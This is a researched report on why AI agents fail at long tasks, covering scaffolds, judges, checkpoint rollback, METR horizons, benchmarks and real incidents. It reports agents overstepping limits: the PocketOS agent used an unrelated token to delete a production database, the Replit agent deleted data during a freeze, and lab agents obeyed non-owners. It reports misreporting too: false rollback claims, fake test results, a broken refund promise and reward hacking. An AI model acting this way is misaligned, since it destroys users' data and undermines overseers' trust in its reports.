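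*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits work into larger pieces and gives the model three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task's requirements, constraints and established facts, and assigns one piece at a time. An executor does that piece in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change anything, then checks what the executor did. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, whatever the executor reported.

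The fresh context removes old mistakes that might otherwise lead to new ones through self-conditioning. The record preserves what later steps need, which would be lost if old turns were just deleted. In one test, an agent with a standard scaffold kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the new scaffold, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors went straight to collecting it. *OneDayAgent* (2026) similarly keeps the user's original request as a fixed reference for every piece of work, so that the agent doesn't drift from it.

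The three-role scaffold raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine desktop programs with the command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The absolute gain was smaller on OSWorld 2.0, where the median desktop task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The model completed nine of its 108 tasks, up from three, and part of that gain may have come from giving the agent more ways to operate the computer. The comparisons also changed the context, the record and the auditing together, so they can't show which helped most.

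Token use varied widely. The scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game tasks, it tripled Qwen's token use but cut that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 by a third, probably because Opus needed fewer repeated rounds. The time limits allowed up to 25 rounds of 40 minutes each, or nearly 17 hours for one task.

A written record preserves only the constraints that someone wrote down, and the model may still ignore those. Wang and colleagues saw agents delete protected files even though the instruction protecting them was still in context.

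### Finding the first wrong step

An auditor helps only if it can recognise a mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot mistakes in 1,000 trajectories of agents answering questions, using software tools and serving customers. Two human experts independently marked each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and settled disagreements by discussion. Once an agent had made a mistake, they marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected itself.

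Twenty models then judged the same trajectories. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking on, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of trajectories. GPT-5.2 with thinking on did so in 57.5%, and the small open model Qwen3-4B in 38.9%. Newer models may do better. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely were too ready to call steps correct, which lets mistakes through.

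An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of succeeding over 100 steps. If a checker caught two-thirds of its mistakes and the agent repaired every one caught, that chance would rise to about 72%. False alarms would offset some of this gain. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps would interrupt a 100-step task about five times.

Fan and colleagues also used judges to choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA. A majority vote gave the right answer 49.1% of the time. The best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on, reached 64.2% by considering both the final answers and the individual steps. With the same method, a weaker Qwen3 model reached only 43.4%, so a poor judge can be worse than a vote. At least one of the eight attempts was right 77.4% of the time. This approach requires eight full attempts as well as the judging, and it works only if the attempts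 have no lasting effects, which rules out tasks such as paying a supplier.

### Tests and rules in ordinary software

When someone can write down an exact rule, ordinary software can check it more cheaply and consistently than a model. In the Hanoi run, for example, a short program rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. A company could have a program multiply the warehouse's count of boxes kept by the agreed price and block any higher payment. This check takes a fraction of a second and would have stopped the $18,400 payment, whatever the agent's own query returned.

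Writing the rules takes most of the effort. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, used a language model to write tests for 82 engineering tasks, which averaged 379 lines of code per task. Tests also catch only the kinds of error their writers anticipated. If the program that checks payments reads the same reused column as the agent, it will approve the same wrong amount.

### Returning to a saved state

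When a test reveals a mistake, the agent may already have changed files that it can't easily restore. AgentRewind therefore saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working files before each model call. If the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It reads the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them.

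Zhuang and colleagues tested this on their 82 tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the tests reported the first requirement it had failed to meet. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
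|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| It continues, with a guard model vetting every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| It starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| It can return to a checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Returning to a checkpoint can work better than starting again, as one task shows. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. In one run, it repaired the library correctly, then used a wrong setting that overwrote the damaged files. When it continued from there, it could not recreate them exactly. Starting again restored the files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the point just before it, which preserved the repairs,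 and then finished the task.

Both parts of the checkpoint matter. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, the agent's history no longer matched its files, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, and leaving out the note gave 51.2%. Damage to the files therefore did more harm in these tasks than misleading text in the context.

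These results are fairly good evidence that early errors cause later failures, since removing their effects often let the same model succeed. However, starting again with notes produced about 16 of the 26 percentage points that GPT-5.4 gained, so much of the benefit may come from having another try with better information. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success between AgentRewind and starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhuang and colleagues also resumed 50 failed runs from where they had ended. Rewinding rescued 30% of them and continuing rescued 8%, so damage that the agent could undo does not explain most of the failures.

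Zhuang and colleagues also designed their tasks so that doing the work in the wrong order would cause failure, which favoured rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks they did not choose, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both sets of tasks, the agent learned from tests that something was wrong. In the invoice case, it gets no such signal, so it would have no reason to go back.

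Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on tokens or time and do not report how much of either AgentRewind used. AgentRewind has to save the files at every step and repeat any work done after the chosen checkpoint. The guard model, a small model that blocked any action it classified as unsafe, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, presumably by blocking actions that the tasks required.

### Actions that nobody can undo

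AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder. It can bring back a backup deleted from that folder, but not one deleted from a remote server, and it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. After a rewind past a payment, the agent might pay again unless its note mentioned the payment, because its context would have returned to a point before it paid.

How a company sets up its systems partly determines whether an action can be reversed. A payment scheduled for the next morning can still be cancelled overnight, and a server can keep deleted backups for 30 days. These delays give people and software time to find a mistake, but suppliers wait longer for their money and the company pays for more storage. Once the money has left, getting the supplier to return $1,840 is a new task that may fail, since the supplier can dispute the amount or go bankrupt.

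If an action can't be reversed, errors have to be caught before it happens. A scaffold can put a proposed payment to a vote, have a model check it, test it against a fixed rule or hold it for a person's approval. Each of these will still miss some errors. If an agent gets 100 payments a month wrong, a check that catches 90% of them lets ten through.

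## Benchmarks of realistic long work: how far agents get and how consistently

Checking, voting and rolling back can help an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. A company deciding how much work to hand over also needs to know how long a job an agent can finish, and whether it would finish the same job again. Benchmarks of realistic work cover both, but researchers have measured job length much more thoroughly than consistency.

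### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR's suite of January 2026 contains 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To measure human times, METR has professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience do the tasks. It combines the times from their successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

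METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Software marks each run as a pass or a failure, and people review suspicious passes because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

The horizon comes from a logistic curve fitted to these results, which METR set out in a March 2026 analysis of its own method:

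p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit chooses two numbers for each agent: the 50% horizon h, and a slope β that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4. An agent with a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a gentler slope makes it shorter still. According to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR first put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.81, and the same curve then gives the horizons at higher success rates:

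| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

METR publishes no figure for 99% success, partly because flawed tasks would make it unreliable. If two tasks in 100 are broken, a perfect agent scores only 98%. When METR revised its suite in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), it dropped 15 of the earlier 170 tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

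An agent's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for an agent, and agents sometimes fail tasks they can do. Failures on very easy tasks can lower the 80% horizon while raising the 50% horizon. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR recalculated it, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the agent's record was now strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The real failures on short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which raises the success rate it predicts for very long tasks.

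### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the stated motivation is close to the error-compounding explanation: agents often seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps. The estimates have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
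|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from the January 2026 revision, and in March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in METR's first estimate because the task suite changed. The revision raised GPT-5's figure by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the choice of tasks affects how fast progress appears to be.

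*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is the source of the figures for Opus 4.6. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding roughly 40. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update is the source of the week-long horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and it found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who relays a report by The Information. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of the range Cotra had considered likely.

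METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and agents did much worse on them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

These results are hard to attribute to task length. An evaluation can be useless because its central idea is bad, even if the agent carried out each step carefully. These tasks also lack the quick, definite feedback that reinforcement learning uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar divide. The three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Both findings fit the training explanation better than the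 compounding-error explanation. However, METR's researchers may have applied a stricter standard than a scoring program would, which would account for part of the difference.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that software can check. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge, and other people. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time, because someone who already knows the project would be faster. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

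METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Automatic scoring also overstates their performance. In a follow-up from August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality, which make code harder to maintain but don't show up in tests of whether it works.

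AI companies' internal records show how agents perform on real work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If that figure is representative, the agents' 50% horizon on this work (the task length at which they succeed half the time) was around two or three hours, when METR was measuring a horizon of about a week.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success, using models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate the horizons METR would have measured. For matched models, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He also estimated that the best model of 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore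 about 12 minutes.

The larger ratio is less fair because it can compare one company's best model with another company's everyday use. Even the ratio of 33 compares a reconstruction with an internal record, and the two define success differently. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks were impossible, which could matter a great deal at a high success rate. If a fifth of the researchers' requests at every length were impossible or too vague to satisfy, a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%, and a very good but imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. The internal data are therefore strong evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents finish in practice, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap.

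### Projects that clients paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

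In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. All the agents tested predate the models of 2026, so these scores don't describe what current agents can do, but they are still useful for comparing two benchmarks at one moment. METR's curve for GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a slope of 0.81, predicts that it would succeed on about 21% of tasks of 11.5 hours. That prediction already accounts for task length, so the difference from its actual 1.7% must come from the kind of work or the way people judged it.

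Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the failed projects, incomplete work in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in about 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15% (a project could have several problems). One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. Poor drawing would disappoint the client on a short project too, but the inconsistent views look more like a problem of length, because the agent had to keep many later choices in line with an earlier one. The best results were in audio editing, image creation, report writing and data collection from websites, where agents could work mostly with text, code or media generators.

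### Running a vending machine for months

Other failures appear only when an agent has to keep a simple activity going for a long time. In *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each day's work is simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

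Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first test, finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. A typical collapse began when an agent treated an order as delivered on the expected date and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

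In that run, an early error clearly shaped everything after it. The original mistake was easy to fix, since the goods would have arrived soon enough, but the agent's response to it caused most of the damage. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when agents collapsed and when their context filled up, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they fail because they run out of context.

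Newer models have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. Both results were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. Newer models also collapsed less often, but a shop owner might still object to how an agent earned a high balance. Opus 4.6, which had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. This added about $3.50 to its score, but a real company would be accountable for the broken promise.

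### Succeeding eight times running

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A company that gives an agent the same kind of task every day may care more about pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced this measure. If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

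To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

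If the agent instead always completes the same nine of every ten tasks and always fails the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each invoice could get any of them wrong, so someone in the finance department has to check them all. If the agent fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest.

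Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which corresponds to a pass^6 of around 33%. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, pass^6 would be 1.6%. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of just under 25%, compared with about 2% if the attempts were independent. Both agents were more consistent than their averages suggest because many of their failures were concentrated in tasks they could rarely or never do. But GPT-4o's success rate still fell by more than half when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

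Pass^k doesn't measure when in an attempt an agent fails. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded this in an artificial task modelled on a psychology experiment with marshmallows. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the task, or wait for a larger one. Over 84,540 attempts by eight older or smaller models, 17.6% took the small reward, and 6.2% did so at the outset. More than a third of the failures therefore happened before a long run or an earlier mistake could have contributed. The task involves no skill, and the researchers told some agents to act like children who crave sweets, so the percentages don't carry over to business work. Few benchmarks of realistic work report when failures happen, although recording it would be just as easy.

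### Scoring reliability separately from capability

In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed a fuller set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often. Their 12 measures fall under four headings, and three of these bear directly on long workflows:

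| Property | What the researchers measured | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, through similar actions and at similar cost | The agent pays $16,560 on Monday and would pay the same on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Whether success survives a failing tool, a changed data format or a reworded request | "Pay what we owe" and "settle this bill" lead to the same payment |
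| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right | The agent reports low confidence on the payments it gets wrong |

The fourth is safety, which covers broken rules and how severe the harm is when an agent fails. The researchers scored these properties separately from accuracy, so an agent that always fails a task in the same way counts as consistent. Separate scores let readers compare a weak but dependable agent with a strong but erratic one.

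They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and τ-bench. Accuracy had risen substantially from the oldest models to the newest, but reliability had improved only a little. Agents often failed on a repeat attempt at a task they had already solved. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most coped well with tool failures, as in Kraishan's experiment, but were more sensitive to the wording of the request. The simple version of the theory that agents fail in unfamiliar situations doesn't explain this sensitivity well, because a reworded request to pay a bill is probably similar to something in a model's training data.

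GAIA and τ-bench tasks are short by the standards of late 2026, so the study shows only how consistently agents do fairly brief work. It also predates all the models that can finish a week's work. Predictability would probably help a finance department most, because an agent that can identify which payments it may have got wrong can hold them for review. A company can manage a 5% error rate much more cheaply if most of the errors are in the 10% of payments that the agent flags.

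### How far to trust the numbers

Several objections to METR's horizons concern measurement, and they don't all imply that the horizons are overestimated or all imply that they are underestimated. The suite ran out of hard tasks in early 2026. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longer tasks that METR added in November allow it to measure longer horizons, but METR had to estimate how long they take people. Even in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

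These estimates are rough. METR calculates that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

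A few tasks can also change the result. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

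Other corrections lengthen the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in late November and counted people who had tried a task and failed. Leaving them out makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it might still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

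The rapid growth is therefore much better established than any particular horizon. None of these corrections comes close to a factor of 33, so they can't explain the gap between METR's figures and the companies' internal records. Messy work and stricter standards of success are more likely causes.

### Whether reliability is catching up

METR's figures seem at first to show reliability falling behind. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, from 59 minutes to 12 hours. The 80% horizon grew between four and five times, from 15 minutes to a little over an hour, so it fell from a quarter of the 50% horizon to about a tenth.

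Part of this widening comes from the fitted curve. When its failures on tasks under 15 minutes were counted as successes, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours, which brings the ratio back to about a quarter. METR also considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar. But the failures on short tasks were real, and they matter most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. If a model completes tasks that take an expert 12 hours about half the time but still occasionally fails a ten-minute task, a person has to check the short tasks too.

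Reliability is clearly improving in absolute terms. An agent that completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time is more dependable than one that does so only on 15-minute tasks. The Princeton results suggest that reliability lagged behind capability up to early 2026, but there is no comparable study of the models released since. Newer models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in Hong's test, but that could reflect a lack of skill as much as inconsistency, so it doesn't show whether reliability still lags.

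For a company with a fixed standard, the absolute length of the horizon matters most. If the company leaves an agent unsupervised only on tasks it gets right 99% of the time, GPT-5's curve puts the limit at tasks of about 30 seconds in August 2025. If the 99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one hour after about seven doublings, in September 2027. This projection is very uncertain because it relies on the part of the curve with the least data and assumes that the trend continues. It also applies only to METR's clean software tasks, which have clear instructions and a program to check the answer. Agents would probably take longer to reach 99% on an hour-long task such as tracing a disputed delivery through emails, spreadsheets and phone calls.

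## Case reports of agents failing in real organisations

Unlike a failed benchmark run, an agent's failure inside a company can destroy live data or spend real money. Reports of these failures often describe what access the agent had and which safeguards were missing. The people who write them usually have something to defend, so it helps to have accounts from more than one side. In the PocketOS case, both the company that lost its data and the company that hosted it published accounts.

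### The production database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what happened next:

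1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't work.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

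The volume held the production database, with the live records of PocketOS's customers. Deleting it took nine seconds.

The agent's first clear error was choosing to delete a volume without checking what was on it. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation spread widely, but it is poor evidence of the cause. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out that an agent can write a fluent explanation that has no causal connection to what it did. Crane also showed the interviewer his project's rules file, which contained instructions never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. Wang and colleagues would probably classify the failure as catastrophic forgetting, their term for breaking an instruction that is still in context.

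Several safeguards that might have stopped the agent were missing. The token gave access to everything in Crane's Railway account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same command sent by software took effect at once. The backups that Crane could see disappeared along with the volume.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab said that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway hadn't made this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, which presumably belonged to the live service, so even a token limited to that service's project might have allowed the deletion.

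On Saturday morning, car rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that the data were back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway had kept off-site copies for disasters, and that its chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane had feared, but small businesses that had never used the agent bore much of the disruption. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

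### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"). He then told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show him all changes before making them (SFist, 2025). Like the PocketOS confession, the agent's account doesn't reliably identify the first wrong step.

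After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Rollbacks include database changes, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. NDTV reports that he also accused the agent of hiding bugs with made-up data and false test results.

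The agent could delete the data because it had permission to change the live database while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Lemkin lost time and confidence in the product, and Masad promised him a refund.

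Nine months later, PocketOS's agent ran on a much stronger model and also destroyed live data against explicit instructions. Two cases are too few to tell whether such failures became rarer in between, but the more capable model could still make this kind of mistake.

### Anthropic's office shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, the creator of Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

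For the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Few weeks still ended in a loss. Because the model, tools and instructions changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic nevertheless considered the required procedure one of the most effective changes.

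A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Shared blind spots also weaken voting among similar models. On some nights the agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

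People still had to intervene when something unusual came up. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent offered the employee who had reported it a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. These situations were unusual for a shopkeeper, but the model had presumably read about onion futures and minimum wages, so it failed to apply what it knew rather than meeting something missing from its training.

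The damage was small because Anthropic owned the shop, its own staff were the customers, and the agent couldn't make purchases without a person. Many of those customers were trying to trick it, so the results are better evidence of its weaknesses than of how it would perform in ordinary trading. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later manipulated a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

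By June 2026, Andon Labs had agents running a shop and a café. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think people could do much better at running the vending machine. But the same article reports that another of the company's agents struggled when about 25 journalists gave it dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. A false entry in an agent's notes can cause further errors, because the agent has no reason to buy something it has already marked as bought. In this case the agent recovered, and the goods arrived just in time.

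Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee in August for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, which limited in advance what Luna's mistakes could cost them. In September, Slashdot relayed a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A new shop can lose money for many reasons, so the report isn't evidence of any particular failure by Luna.

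### Agents that anyone could give orders to

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a laboratory rather than a company, but they published the conversations, so readers can follow each failure step by step. They gave six agents, running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, email accounts, a shared chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. Each ran on an isolated virtual machine. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail.

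In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret. The agent agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete her email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it considered alternatives and offered to reset its whole email setup, which she approved twice. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail and left her message untouched on the provider's server. The agent reported that the secret was gone, and its owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

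The agent asked the researcher for confirmation before the reset, but the researcher had no authority over the mailbox and nothing to lose if the reset went wrong. Human approval protects an organisation only if the person giving it has the authority to decide.

Other failures used up the owner's resources. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Another researcher sent agents more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents didn't warn their owner that storage was running out.

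Shapira and colleagues also told two agents to keep answering each other, and the conversation lasted at least nine days. This is weaker evidence of a malfunction because the agents were following an instruction. The two agents used about 60,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a single Vending-Bench run can use.

Shapira and colleagues separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They treat the missing deletion tool as contingent, but consider it fundamental that a language model receives instructions and other people's text in the same stream and so can't reliably identify who is entitled to give it orders. The agents did refuse some improper requests, including requests to forge an email's sender and to alter stored messages, even when researchers kept pressing them.

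### Security tests that reached real systems

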